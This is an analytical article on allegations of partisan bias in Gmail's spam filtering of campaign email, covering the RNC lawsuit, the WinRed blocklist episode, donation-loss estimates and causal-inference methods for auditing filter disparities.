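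After the ruling on good faith, the RNC amended its complaint. In July 2024, Calabretta dismissed it again in *Republican Nat. Committee v. Google LLC* (2024), this time with prejudice, so the RNC could not refile. Courthouse News reported in *GOP suit against Google tossed* that he found no valid claim under California's unfair competition law and no other law that Google might have broken. The law professor Eric Goldman, writing after the RNC had also lost its appeal, said in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* (2026) that the judge had now rejected Google's Section 230 defence, mistakenly in Goldman's view, and dismissed the case because the claims were deficient.

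In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal that January without discussing the study. The three judges rejected the RNC's claims under California's common-carrier and civil rights laws largely because the RNC sends mail to Gmail users but is not a Gmail user itself. They added that requiring Google to owe senders a duty of care could discourage useful spam filtering. The case ended before the parties exchanged evidence, so no court examined the information that Iqbal and colleagues had lacked, namely Gmail's complaint records and the senders' reputations.

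## What have later tests revealed about why campaign emails go to spam?

In 2025 a dispute about donation links revealed some of the information on sender reputation that the NC State researchers and the courts had lacked. It began when Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the NRSC and other Republican clients, noticed that Gmail was putting warnings on emails that linked to WinRed, which processes online donations for Republican campaigns. WinRed's Democratic counterpart is ActBlue.

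PJ Media's *Google Accused of Sending GOP Fundraisers Directly to Spam* (2025) describes a test by the firm Targeted Victory. The firm sent two fundraising emails that were identical except for the donation link, which went to WinRed in one and ActBlue in the other. Gmail delivered the ActBlue version and flagged the WinRed version. The firm wrote in a memo that this was "not a coincidence."

Targeted Victory first told Google about the problem on 30 June, Barrabi (2025) reported in the New York Post article *Google scraps Gmail ‘blacklist’ that labeled GOP fundraiser emails ‘dangerous’*. Google's support staff initially blamed local settings, according to PJ Media, but on 22 July they confirmed that Gmail treated WinRed links as "suspicious". Since Google agreed that the link was the problem, the size of the test hardly matters.

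### What the link test isolates

Let s(m, l) be the chance that Gmail sends message m to spam when it contains link l. Targeted Victory measured:

effect of the link's domain = s(m, WinRed) − s(m, ActBlue)

The message was the same in both cases, so its wording, format and length cannot explain the difference. This is a cleaner comparison than matching emails by their features, as Iqbal and colleagues had to do. But the two domains differ in more than the party they serve. Each has its own record of user complaints, security reports and blocklist entries, and the test measures the combined effect of all these differences.

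Two different filters would produce the same result. One looks up each link's domain in a database of bad domains, finds WinRed there, and would treat any other business in the database the same way. The other has learned to penalise Republican mail and uses the WinRed link to identify it. A tester could tell them apart by sending the same message with a link to a new donation page on a domain that has no history. The first filter would let the message through, while the second might still catch it from the candidate's name and the slogans.

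The version with the ActBlue link is a small piece of evidence that Gmail does not heavily penalize Republican wording. If the shared text was a Republican appeal, as one would expect from a Republican firm, then Gmail delivered that appeal once the WinRed link was gone. A heavy penalty on the wording would have sent both versions to spam. In an earlier RNC test, which came up in the party's lawsuit, changing only the link also moved the mail between inbox and spam.

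The effect is still politically harmful. Ryan Lyk, WinRed's chief executive, said about 7,000 campaigns use the platform, including Donald Trump's. Democrats do not use it, so a penalty on WinRed's domain falls almost entirely on one party and produces a gap in outcomes even if the filter has no information about parties.

### Spam traps and shared blocklists

A *spam trap* is an email address that exists only to catch unsolicited mail. Nobody uses it to send mail or open accounts, so there should be no reason to send it a newsletter. Senders typically reach one by collecting addresses from websites or buying a list of uncertain origin. Companies that run many traps can see who is mailing people without permission, and they share that information with mail providers.

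One such company is the Estonian firm Koli-Lõks, which owns most of the domains it reports on, as its co-founder Atro Tossavainen explained in Spam Resource's *Fun with Spamtrap Data* (2025). He told Krebs on Security (2025), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, that WinRed's emails hit these traps far more often than ActBlue's. A graph the firm published showed a nearly fourfold difference in the last week of July 2025. Many of the traps are on old .com, .org and .net domains that may once have belonged to American organisations, so old American mailing lists could well contain them.

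SURBL, a Dutch company, turns this kind of evidence into a *blocklist*, a database of domains that mail systems can check automatically. When an email arrives, the receiving system looks up the domains in its links. SURBL combines its lists into a single dataset with one entry per domain, and the last part of the entry's numeric code indicates which lists contain it. One of the lists covers domains that senders use to track clicks. SURBL's *Our Reputation Lists* states that the company puts a domain on it only if the senders who use it email people without confirmed opt-in, and gives mail to spam traps as an example. (Confirmed opt-in means that new subscribers have to confirm, usually by clicking a link in an email, that they own the address and want the mail.)

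Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs SURBL, told Krebs on Security that SURBL's own spam traps showed the same pattern as Koli-Lõks's and that politics had nothing to do with it. "It's the mechanics, they should not end up in spamtraps," Dijkxhoorn said. Many of SURBL's trap domains appear publicly only in domain registration records, which makes an innocent sign-up unlikely. Dijkxhoorn thought the fundraisers had harvested some addresses themselves but more probably bought lists.

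This account gives a plausible causal chain. Campaigns email people who never signed up, the emails hit spam traps, SURBL lists the domain in the links, and Gmail marks emails that contain that domain. As in the example of the invented consultant who told campaigns to buy lists, party affects only the first step, and the direct effect of affiliation could be zero.

The fourfold figure is weaker evidence for the chain than it looks. The number of trap hits depends on how much mail a group sends as well as on how bad its lists are:

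trap hits = emails sent × share of emails that go to traps

Suppose Republican campaigns sent 40 million emails in a week and Democratic campaigns sent 10 million, and one in every 100,000 emails from each party went to a trap. The Republicans would have 400 hits and the Democrats 100, although their lists were equally clean. Krebs on Security reports the difference in hits, and Dijkxhoorn described WinRed as "far more aggressive in sending email", so volume may be part of the explanation. The conservative activist Aiden Buzzetti made a stronger claim when he retold the finding in *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*, where he described it as four times the "rate".

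The trap hits in the last week of July also cannot have caused the original listing, because they came a month after Targeted Victory's first complaint to Google. Dijkxhoorn said the pattern was consistent over time. That may well be true, but Dijkxhoorn was defending the decision as head of the company that made it.

On 20 August, SURBL answered an inquiry from WinRed by agreeing to take the platform off its list. According to Barrabi, the email advised WinRed to "be sure that best practices are followed" but did not explain the original listing. *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire*, a defence of SURBL on the trade website emailexpert, presents the removal as a normal response to changing data but does not give the data. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Dijkxhoorn's complaint, two weeks later, that WinRed had shown no interest in investigating the causes.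 If the senders had not changed their practices, it is unclear why the domain no longer belonged on the list.

WinRed, however, wrote in *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down* that SURBL and Spamhaus, another blocklist operator, had labelled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering". Such a label would be strong evidence that someone at a blocklist judged the mail by its politics, and would directly contradict Dijkxhoorn. WinRed did not say which company wrote it, when, or about which emails, so for now it is an allegation by an interested party.

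WinRed also presents its shared platform as a defence, because a company that wants to act against one campaign has to confront all of them. But if a few hundred campaigns buy lists, the shared domain's reputation with spam filters falls for all 7,000, including those that email only people who signed up. A Republican candidate who follows that practice has a reasonable complaint even if SURBL applied its criteria correctly.

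### The FTC's letter and Google's reply

On 28 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, wrote to the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He warned that Gmail's filters might amount to an unfair or deceptive practice (FTC, 2025). Axios noted in *Scoop* (2025) that the letter did not announce an investigation.

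Ferguson's letter relies on press reports about the link test, comments the Republican campaign committees had filed with the FTC, and the RNC's lawsuit, which was then on appeal. He had no new measurements. His understanding from these sources was that Gmail blocks Republican messages but not "similar messages sent by Democrats". The letter does not cite the NC State study, although Krebs on Security reported that it did.

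The two sides dispute whether the messages were similar. Their wording was identical, but a filter that checks the domains in links would treat them as different in an important respect, much as a bank treats two identical loan applications differently if the applicants have different credit histories. By calling the messages "similar," Ferguson assumes that the domain's record should not count. One can argue for that, particularly on behalf of campaigns that did nothing to earn the record, but Ferguson doesn't do so in the letter.

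The letter also alleges that Alphabet may have treated the parties differently "to achieve political objectives". Its evidence for this motive is a footnote about a leaked video of executives who were upset by Trump's election in 2016. The FTC does not strictly need a motive, because, as the letter explains, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. An accidental block on wanted mail might meet that standard, and would better fit the facts that had come out.

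Anne Wall, Google's head of federal government affairs, replied that WinRed's place on SURBL's list, "combined with other signals, resulted in the warning label". After a review, Google had since decided that it could protect users without the list and had stopped using it. The Daily Wire, a conservative news outlet, obtained the reply, and Le Mahieu quoted it in *Google Promises Change After ‘Abuse List’ Labeled GOP Emails ‘Dangerous’*.

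This confirms the middle of the causal chain with evidence from the company that operates the filter, which the NC State researchers could not get. But the company did not say what the other signals were or how much each contributed. If the SURBL list had been decisive, the warnings should have ended when Google dropped it, but they did not end completely. In March 2026 the Republican group Inbox.GOP posted a screenshot, which Townhall reproduced, of a Gmail warning on an NRSC email that a linked WinRed site "has hosted phishing sites before". One screenshot cannot show how common such warnings were, but it does show that Gmail could still flag the link without using SURBL.

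A Google spokesman also repeated to the Post that Gmail's filtering applies to everyone equally, regardless of affiliation. That can be true of Google's own rule, but a filter that relies on another company's list also adopts the judgements behind that list, good or bad. Checking those judgements would require comparing domains with similar trap records to see whether SURBL listed political and non-political ones, and Republican and Democratic ones, at similar rates. Only SURBL has the data for this comparison.

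### What the filtering cost

The largest published estimate of the damage comes from two university researchers, Cameron Ellis in Iowa and Lars Powell in Alabama, who released a study on 7 July 2026. Barrabi (2026) described it in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*. The researchers looked at two periods in 2025:

| Period | Services affected | First-time donations through WinRed, compared with normal |
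|---|---|---|
| February to April | Outlook only | 83% lower |
| 30 June to 15 September | Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo | 75% lower |

The total shortfall was an estimated 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million. For comparison, the three national Republican committees (the RNC, NRSC and NRCC) together raised $377 million that year.

An estimate of this kind subtracts what happened from what would have happened without the filtering:

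missing donations = expected donations − actual donations

The number of actual donations is on record, but the number expected is a forecast, so the estimated loss can be no better than that forecast. The published percentages imply that the researchers expected between 171,000 and 190,000 first-time donations in the two periods and that between 29,000 and 47,000 arrived. That shortfall is too large to be ordinary noise, but it could have causes other than spam filters, and there are a few reasons to be cautious about the figures.

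The longer period starts on 30 June, the day Targeted Victory wrote to Google and also the end of a fundraising quarter, when campaigns push hardest for donations. Giving normally falls in July, particularly in a year without a national election, so the forecast has to account for that seasonal drop. Comparing WinRed with ActBlue over the same weeks would help, because a general summer slump would affect both platforms, while a block on WinRed links would affect only WinRed.

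Another problem is that the period continues past the delisting. It ends on 15 September, the day the Post published its article about Google dropping SURBL. Barrabi wrote that Google had dropped the list after an inquiry from the newspaper on 13 August, without giving the exact day, and SURBL had agreed to remove WinRed on 20 August, the 52nd of the period's 78 days. If the expected donations were spread evenly and giving returned to normal on that day, even a complete stop in the first 51 days would put the total only 65% below expectations. To reach 75%, the shortfall must have continued after the delisting, unless the researchers expected most of the donations early on. Google may have been slow to change its filter, or something besides the blocklist may have been keeping donors away.

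The 83% drop in first-time donations linked to the Outlook fault makes more sense as a drop among Outlook users than as a drop across all donors. The fault could only remove donations from Outlook users, so an 83% drop overall would require them to account for at least 83% of first-time donations. That is implausible when so many Americans use Gmail. But public donation records do not list donors' email addresses, so the researchers would have needed another source of data to measure a drop among Outlook users alone.

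Finally, $117 million divided by 142,126 donations is about $823 each, which is a lot for a first gift in response to an email. The figure is more believable if it includes what new donors would have given later, but then it also depends on a forecast of their future giving. Some donors who missed an email probably gave through a text message or a website instead, and a full accounting would subtract those gifts.

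Even a precise estimate would not settle whether WinRed deserved its listing, because WinRed would have lost the same donations whether or not the listing was justified. Buzzetti, who heads a conservative group called the Bull Moose Project, concedes that the strongest reply to conservative complaints is that the filtering was legitimate. Buzzetti objects instead to the power that a few mailbox providers hold over political fundraising. The estimate supports that objection, since it suggests that a single domain's reputation can be worth tens of millions of dollars. But Buzzetti's headline blames Gmail for all 142,000 missing donations, although the total includes Outlook and Yahoo and an entire episode that didn't involve Gmail.

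Donations from users of several email providers fell at once that summer, and hostility at Google would not explain the drop at Yahoo. A shared blocklist would produce this pattern, as would providers reacting the same way to the same sending habits. Google told the Post that dozens of internet and security companies use one such blocklist, SURBL.

### Inbox.GOP's audit

By 2026 Republicans were collecting their own data. Townhall's *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement Efforts* (2026) reported the first results from Inbox.GOP, which had tracked more than 12,000 campaign emails over 90 days. Gmail put 64% of the Democratic emails and 46% of the Republican ones in the inbox. That gap of 18 percentage points grew to nearly 30 in the final week.

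Inbox.GOP is a partisan project that announced its report as "confirming a serious spam filter bias", and Townhall is a conservative outlet. Neither fact makes the numbers wrong. Democrats could check them by setting up similar accounts, and the result is in the same direction as the NC State figures for Gmail.

The design does improve on the NC State study in one way: Inbox.GOP's accounts open and click on emails from both parties equally, while most of the 2020 accounts never reacted to their mail. This makes them more like the accounts of people who want the emails. If Republican emails did worse only because account owners ignored them, equal engagement should have closed the gap.

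Inbox.GOP's audit does not refute Google's claim that its filters respond to signals such as users' spam reports, although Townhall concluded that it "would seemingly refute" the claim. Like the NC State researchers, Inbox.GOP controlled only what its own accounts did, not what other Gmail users reported. Townhall also mentions no attempt to match the emails or senders, so the 18-point gap is a raw difference in outcomes, unadjusted for differences in what was sent or who sent it.

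Comparing the 18 points with the 59 that Iqbal and colleagues found in 2020 would probably be misleading, because the senders and accounts were different and the filter had changed. Google states in its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* that in November 2025 it began enforcing its rules for bulk senders more strictly, including by rejecting some messages outright. Rejected messages never reach the mailbox, so an audit that counts the messages in each folder will miss them. The 2026 figures may therefore leave out the worst senders.

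Google had stopped using SURBL by September 2025, but the audit found a sizeable gap the following winter, so SURBL's list can't have been the whole explanation.

Differences in technical infrastructure might explain part of the remainder. The Center for Campaign Innovation examined 75 federal campaigns, and Campaign Nucleus, a Republican email vendor, summarised the findings in Email Chaos Theory's *You Mapped the Maze. We Built the Exit* (2026). Of 35 Democratic campaigns, 34 sent their mail through one company, NGP VAN, and 63% of them shared one block of server addresses with years of good history. The 40 Republican campaigns used at least 12 platforms and 25 blocks. One Republican House candidate shared a block with a ski resort, a medical supplier and a bank in Peru. On this account, Republicans are at a disadvantage even though the filter isn't biased against them and they behave no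 worse than Democrats. Campaign Nucleus accepts this explanation but argues that Gmail now gives more weight to a sender's domain than to the server's address, a view that favours the service it sells.

A Republican digital operative wrote in *They Not Like US* that the party really does suffer unfair placement, "and we ALSO abuse our lists". As evidence of the abuse, the operative cited a spare email account that still received messages from organisations whose emails had gone unopened for years. Both claims can be true, and an audit that records only which folder each email lands in cannot show how much of the gap in spam rates each one explains.

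### The Verified Sender Program

In August 2026, Google announced the Gmail Verified Sender Program, a successor to the pilot that ended in January 2023. Senders must register and authenticate their domain, follow the usual rules for bulk mail, and keep their spam complaint rate below the 0.3% limit, averaged over 14 days, according to Spam Resource's *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026). Google can suspend senders who don't meet these requirements.

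Accounts of what senders get in return conflict. The press commonly described a bypass, as Horne did. Greenwood (2026) told campaign professionals the same thing in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*. The New York Times, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, was only slightly more guarded, writing that campaigns could "more easily bypass" the filter. Email professionals disagreed. Cocito (2026), in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, a guide for NGP VAN's Democratic customers, wrote that the program "doesn't bypass Gmail's spam filters or guarantee inbox placement" and that Google still considers reputation. The mailing firm Mailgun, in *Verified, not invited*, also called the headlines an overstatement.

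Google's public statement fits either version. It said the program would "connect people with the emails they want to receive" while leaving users in control. The entry requirements don't settle the question either, because the 0.3% ceiling already applies to ordinary bulk senders. A bypass would be a large benefit for following rules that senders already had to follow, but without one, participants get little beyond a verified identity. Checking which folders the emails reach could show which version is right. Under a true bypass, nearly all mail from verified senders should reach the inbox, whereas under Cocito's version, mail from verified senders with poor reputations should still go to spam.

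The complaint limit also makes the program an unusually good test of the explanation Google has always preferred. People can report only the mail they see. Suppose Gmail delivers half of a campaign's emails to the inboxes of its supporters, who report 0.1% of them, and sends the other half to the spam folders of people who would report 0.5% if they saw them. The measured complaint rate is 0.1%. If Gmail then moves everything to the inbox, the rate rises to 0.3%, and the campaign loses its place in the program. Many of a party's senders would fail this way if its mail really were unwanted, but if the filter had treated the party unfairly, its complaint rates would stay low after its mail reached the inbox.

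Amanda Elliott, a Republican digital strategist, told the Times that the program "could be a put-up or shut-up moment" for those alleging bias. The spokesman for the Republicans' House committee welcomed it as a chance to fix the problem. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic fundraiser, thought Google had given in to a false story about partisan filtering and expected users to be overwhelmed with appeals. Some other Democrats hoped to benefit from the program because their party has generally been better at raising money online.

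### Which results would favour which explanation?

The explanations make different predictions, and most of the tests would be cheap for anyone with access to the senders or to Google's records.

| Test | If affiliation itself carries a penalty | If the donation link's domain is the problem | If the campaigns' sending practices are the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican campaigns replace the WinRed link with one on a new, clean domain | Their mail still does worse | The gap closes | Campaigns with bad lists still do worse |
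| Compare campaigns of both parties with equal complaint and trap rates | A gap remains | A gap remains wherever the links differ | The gap closes |
| Deliver verified mail from both parties to the inbox and count complaints | Complaint rates are similar | Complaint rates are similar | Republican rates are higher |

The tests are more useful together than separately. For instance, high complaint rates in the last row could reflect bad lists or recipients' hostility to Republicans, so it would also help to know whether the people complaining had signed up. The explanations can be true at the same time, and the 2025 evidence suggests that at least the second and third were. Nobody has yet published a test that isolates the first.

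The midterm elections of November 2026 should have produced the data for the last row. Google knows which committees enrolled, where their mail went and how many people reported it, but figures by party do not appear to be public. The available data come from Murmuration's *Campaign Communication and Civic Engagement* (2026), a survey of 4,650 Americans. It found that 54% had received political emails or texts at least daily in the months before the election. About 37% had received messages that made them think less of a candidate or organisation they otherwise supported, and the share was nearly the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

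That result is weak evidence against the idea that only one party annoys its own supporters. But the survey covers texts as well as emails, and people who report irritation in a survey may not mark the messages as spam. It also cannot capture people who never asked for the mail, whose complaints and abandoned addresses are central to SURBL's account of what went wrong.

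## Which differences between the parties should an audit control for?

An auditor who obtained Gmail's complaint records and SURBL's spam-trap data would still have to decide whether to control for them. *Controlling for* a variable means comparing only emails or senders with the same value of that variable. Adding or dropping a control, such as complaints, changes what the comparison measures, and a causal diagram helps show how.

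### From party to spam folder

A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second, even if everything else in the diagram stayed the same. For campaign email, five variables cover most of the ground: affiliation, content, sender conduct, recipients' complaints and the filter's decision. The arrows run:

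- from affiliation to content and to conduct, because the parties campaign on different issues and hire different consultants
- from content and conduct to complaints, because people report mail that annoys them or that they never asked for
- from affiliation straight to complaints, because some people report a party's mail out of dislike for the party
- from content, conduct and complaints to the decision
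- from affiliation straight to the decision, which is the arrow in dispute

The outcome gap mixes all of these routes. To separate them, let x stand for the values of the three mediators (content, conduct and complaints) and D(A, x), as before, for the probability that the filter flags an email with those values when party A sends it. Three quantities then need different assumptions:

total disparity = P(flag | A) − P(flag | B)

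controlled direct effect at x = D(A, x) − D(B, x)

natural direct effect = sum over x of P(x | A) × [D(A, x) − D(B, x)]

The total disparity, meaning the gap in outcomes between the parties, equals the total effect of party affiliation only if nothing influences both a campaign's party and how the filter treats its emails. A candidate's home state could influence both, since it affects which party the candidate joins and what the campaign's emails are about.

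The controlled direct effect compares the parties at one chosen value of x, such as an urgent appeal from a sender with few complaints. The effect can differ in size or even direction between kinds of email. To estimate it for one kind from ordinary mail, an auditor must have measured every common cause of affiliation and the decision, and every common cause of the mediators and the decision. Both parties must also have sent emails of that kind.

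The natural direct effect averages these differences over the mail that party A sends. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (Veitch, Sridhar and Blei, 2019) uses this form to study gender labels on Reddit comments. In theory, the effect compares A's mail with an imaginary stream in which B sends exactly what A would have sent. Because nobody can observe that stream, the formula needs two further assumptions. One is that the auditor has measured every common cause of affiliation and the mediators. The other is that affiliation does not affect any common cause of a mediator and the decision.

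That last condition fails easily. Suppose an auditor treats complaints as the only mediator. Party influences which mailing firm a campaign hires, and the firm affects both complaints and, through its servers' reputation, the decision. Even with perfect records of which firm each campaign hired, the auditor generally could not determine the natural direct effect. The auditor can avoid this problem by treating the firm and the complaints as a single set of mediators, but then cannot say how much each contributes.

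No diagram shows which arrows are fair, so the choice of controls remains partly a value judgement.

### Splitting a gap into content and treatment

Suppose 70% of party A's mail is aggressive and the rest is ordinary, and the filter flags 90% of the aggressive mail and 20% of the ordinary mail. For party B, 30% of the mail is aggressive, and the filter flags 80% of the aggressive mail and 10% of the rest. The filter therefore flags 69% of A's mail and 31% of B's, a gap of 38 percentage points.

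In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a gap. Demographers wanted to know, for example, how much of the difference between two places' death rates came from one having an older population. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, give the formulas for the two parts, which in terms of email are:

content part = sum over kinds of mail of (A's share − B's share) × (average of the two flag rates)

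treatment part = sum over kinds of mail of (average of the two shares) × (A's flag rate − B's flag rate)

The content part is 0.4 × 85 − 0.4 × 15 = 28 points. The treatment part is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points. Most of the gap comes from what the parties send, but the filter also flags A's mail 10 points more often than B's mail of the same kind.

Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately developed a regression version in 1973 to study wages. It can handle measurements such as years of schooling as well as categories. Many researchers call the family of methods "Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder", but Oaxaca and Sierminska consider the label misleading because Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression version. Kitagawa's version has a practical advantage for audits because it needs only shares and rates, which a mail provider could publish without exposing anyone's email.

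The neat split of 28 and 10 depends on A's penalty being the same for both kinds of mail. Now imagine a second filter that treats A's mail exactly as the first did but flags 45% of B's aggressive mail and 25% of its ordinary mail. The totals are still 69% and 31%. The split, however, now depends on whose rates and whose mail the auditor uses as the reference:

| Reference | Content part | Treatment part |
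|---|---|---|
| A's flag rates, B's mix of mail | 28 points | 10 points |
| Averages of the two parties | 18 points | 20 points |
| B's flag rates, A's mix of mail | 8 points | 30 points |

All three rows are arithmetically correct. The top row shows how much more often the filter would flag B's mail if it treated it as A's. The bottom row shows how much less often the filter would flag A's mail if it treated it as B's. If the division into aggressive and ordinary mail captures everything relevant, the bottom figure of 30 points is A's natural direct effect. The controlled direct effects are 45 points against A for aggressive mail and 5 points in A's favour for ordinary mail, so no single figure for the treatment gap describes both kinds of mail.

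Economists call this the index problem. Giesecke and Jann's *Decomposition methods* lists several proposed answers, including one that weights each group's rates by its size. If A sent three-quarters of all the mail, the treatment part under that rule would be 15 points. A campaign's lawyer could therefore choose a respectable method that gives 10 points or one that gives 30, so an audit that reports only one figure should explain the choice. The bottom row seems the most natural choice for a complaint by party A, since it concerns the emails A actually sent.

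*Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the method to ethnic and gender differences in the UK, points out that the treatment part also includes the effect of anything the researchers did not observe. It therefore doesn't measure discrimination directly, though wage studies have often read it that way. Suppose the first filter adds 50 percentage points to an email's chance of being flagged if its sender is on a blocklist, and within each kind of mail A's senders are on the list 20 percentage points more often than B's. The blocklist difference alone would produce the whole 10 points.

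### Controlling for too little and for too much

Leaving out a relevant difference, as in the blocklist example, produces *omitted-variable bias*. Controlling for everything available can cause the opposite error, which *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes as *included-variable bias*. It arises when the controls contain stand-ins for the group itself or factors that have no good reason to affect the decision.

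Their legal example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with the job. An analyst who compared Black and white workers only when they had the same schooling would have found a smaller racial gap, or none, because schooling was the requirement in dispute. Similarly, an analyst who controlled for neighbourhood would find no discrimination in redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in minority areas.

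Jung and colleagues showed how much the choice of controls can matter, using records of 2.2 million street stops by New York police from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for minorities as for white people. After the researchers controlled for everything officers had recorded before the frisk, the ratio fell to about 1.2. But some of the recorded details, such as "furtive movements", were correlated with race and were weak predictors of whether someone had a weapon.

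They therefore used *risk-adjusted regression* instead. They predicted each person's chance of carrying a weapon from all the available information, including race, and then compared frisk rates among people with the same predicted chance. The odds of being frisked were about twice as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people who were equally likely to be armed. The adjusted disparity was larger than the raw one because the white people police stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon (2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people).

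The researchers also simulated officers who never took race into account. Risk-adjusted regression still found odds 1.6 to 1.7 times as high for minorities, because the simulated officers reacted to factors related to race but not to weapons. The regression with every control correctly found almost no direct effect of race. Controlling for everything therefore tests whether the decision-maker used race, while adjusting for risk tests whether the factors used were justified by the purpose of the decision.

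A similar audit of a spam filter would predict how likely recipients are to want each email, then compare emails from parties A and B that have the same predicted likelihood. Suppose the filter penalises capital letters, party A uses more of them, and recipients don't mind them. An audit that controls for capital letters would find no bias. A risk-adjusted audit would find that A's emails go to spam more often than equally welcome emails from B, and the provider would have to explain why capital letters should count.

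However, an auditor needs to know which emails people wanted, and this information is missing for messages in the spam folder. Police likewise find out whether someone has a weapon only if they search, so Jung and colleagues had to assume that unsearched people carried weapons as often as searched people with the same recorded features.

### When the complaints are partisan

The complaint rate is the hardest variable to classify, because a high rate can reflect either a bad mailing list or dislike of the party. No published study seems to have measured how much of the complaint rate for political email comes from dislike.

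If that share is large, controlling for complaints can hide a penalty and even make the filter seem to favour the penalised party. Suppose all senders get complaints from people who never signed up, but A's senders also get one per thousand emails from political opponents. An auditor compares a sender from each party, both with two complaints per thousand. All of the complaints about B's sender come from people who never signed up, but only half of those about A's sender do, so A's sender has the better list. If the filter also counts spam-trap hits, which depend on the quality of the list, it will flag B's sender more often. An audit that controls for complaints but lacks the trap data would report that the filter favours A.

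In this example, the filter has no information about party, but partisan hostility is hurting A. If both senders had equally good lists, A would get more complaints and therefore worse placement. Statisticians call complaints a *collider* here because party and list quality both affect them. Holding a collider fixed makes its causes appear related even when they are not.

Jung and colleagues discuss a compromise by the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who proposed keeping variables like this in the regression but limiting their weight to a level the auditor can justify. They add that such limits are difficult to set and defend. With email, a provider could at least count complaints separately for people who confirmed a subscription. These people can still turn against a party, but their addresses are less likely to have come from a bought list.

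A more modest option is to publish the gap both with and without a control for complaints, controlling for list quality both times. Readers could then see how much the verdict depends on complaints, the disputed variable. They still would not know which figure is right, because that depends on whether a provider should act on its users' dislikes whatever their source.

### Holding the text fixed

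Content is easier to obtain than complaint records but harder to reduce to a few controls. If an auditor matched emails on every word, only nearly identical messages would match. Iqbal and colleagues instead counted topic words and paired emails by propensity score, which can pair texts that look nothing alike. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen developed a method that also compares topics, and used it to study censorship on Chinese social media.

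Their method begins with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. The program also calculates how strongly each document's words are associated with the treated group. The researchers then match documents on both measures and on other facts, such as a user's past censorship, and read the matched pairs to check that they are alike. They found that users whose posts had been censored were more likely to be censored later than users whose similar posts stayed up. Censorship had no effect on how many posts users later wrote.

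Reading the matched pairs can also uncover variables that nobody thought to measure. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) describes a study in which researchers read the free-text notes for a few closely matched people and realised that they might have failed to account for interest in playing sports. They searched the remaining notes for keywords, added two variables and repeated the match, but the result barely changed. Someone auditing a spam filter could do the same with pairs of emails in which only one went to spam.

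Text matching suits campaign email less well than it suits censorship. Roberts and colleagues advise against their method when the text is a result of the treatment, and a campaign's wording is partly a result of its party. Matching on wording removes the part of party's effect that operates through wording, so the comparison can at best estimate a direct effect. The method also matches on how strongly the words lean toward the treated group. If the treatment is party, this means comparing Republican and Democratic emails that sound equally Republican, and there may not be many.

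The choice of topic can also be part of the alleged bias. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) uses text matching to control for topic selection when comparing thirteen news sources for bias. Controlling for topic makes sense for judging tone, but an outlet that reports only one party's scandals could pass such a test.

Veitch and colleagues treat text as a mediator. They use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a document, and train it to predict both the treatment and the outcome. This is meant to keep the information that matters for the comparison and discard the rest. They used about 90,000 comments from three Reddit forums to test whether a label giving the author's gender affected a comment's score after accounting for its text.

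On a forum about the dating site OkCupid, comments with a male label scored 0.18 lower on a logarithmic scale. Adjusting for the text reduced the gap to 0.10 or 0.15, depending on how the calculation used the same embedding. The text therefore accounted for either 44% or 17% of the gap, which leaves the size of the effect uncertain, though its direction looks fairly secure.

Their tests on simulated outcomes also suggest that an auditor can't assume adjusting for text will improve an estimate. When the true effect was 1.00 and the text badly distorted the raw comparison, adjustment improved the estimate from 3.48 to 1.14 or 0.94. When the text distorted the comparison very little and the outcomes were noisy, adjustment worsened the estimate from 0.99 to 1.50 or 2.07. In one test, an off-the-shelf embedding without the special training produced an estimate of −15.0.

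*Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reviews the field and describes newer methods that use larger language models. It also repeats an older warning that researchers can find spurious effects if they choose their measures and estimate effects using the same texts. They can avoid this by splitting the data in two and using one part for each step. But better models can't supply facts that are missing from the text. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) makes this point about medical records, where free text often lacks key information about the patient. Similarly, a campaign email doesn't show how many people complained about its sender.

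Researchers can also create the texts themselves. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) adjust a language model's internal features to generate texts that differ in a chosen property. They found that simple comparisons of these texts were still substantially biased, because changing one property tends to change others. A model asked to make an email more Republican might also make it angrier or longer, and a filter might react to those changes.

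### When the wording reveals the party

Controlling for more of the text makes it more believable that nothing relevant is missing, but it also makes comparable emails harder to find. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, work out how serious this conflict is. Many estimation methods need *strict overlap*:

η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η

Here e(x) is the probability that an email with features x comes from party A, and η is a fixed number between 0 and 0.5. If η is 0.1, every kind of email must have at least a 10% chance of coming from each party.

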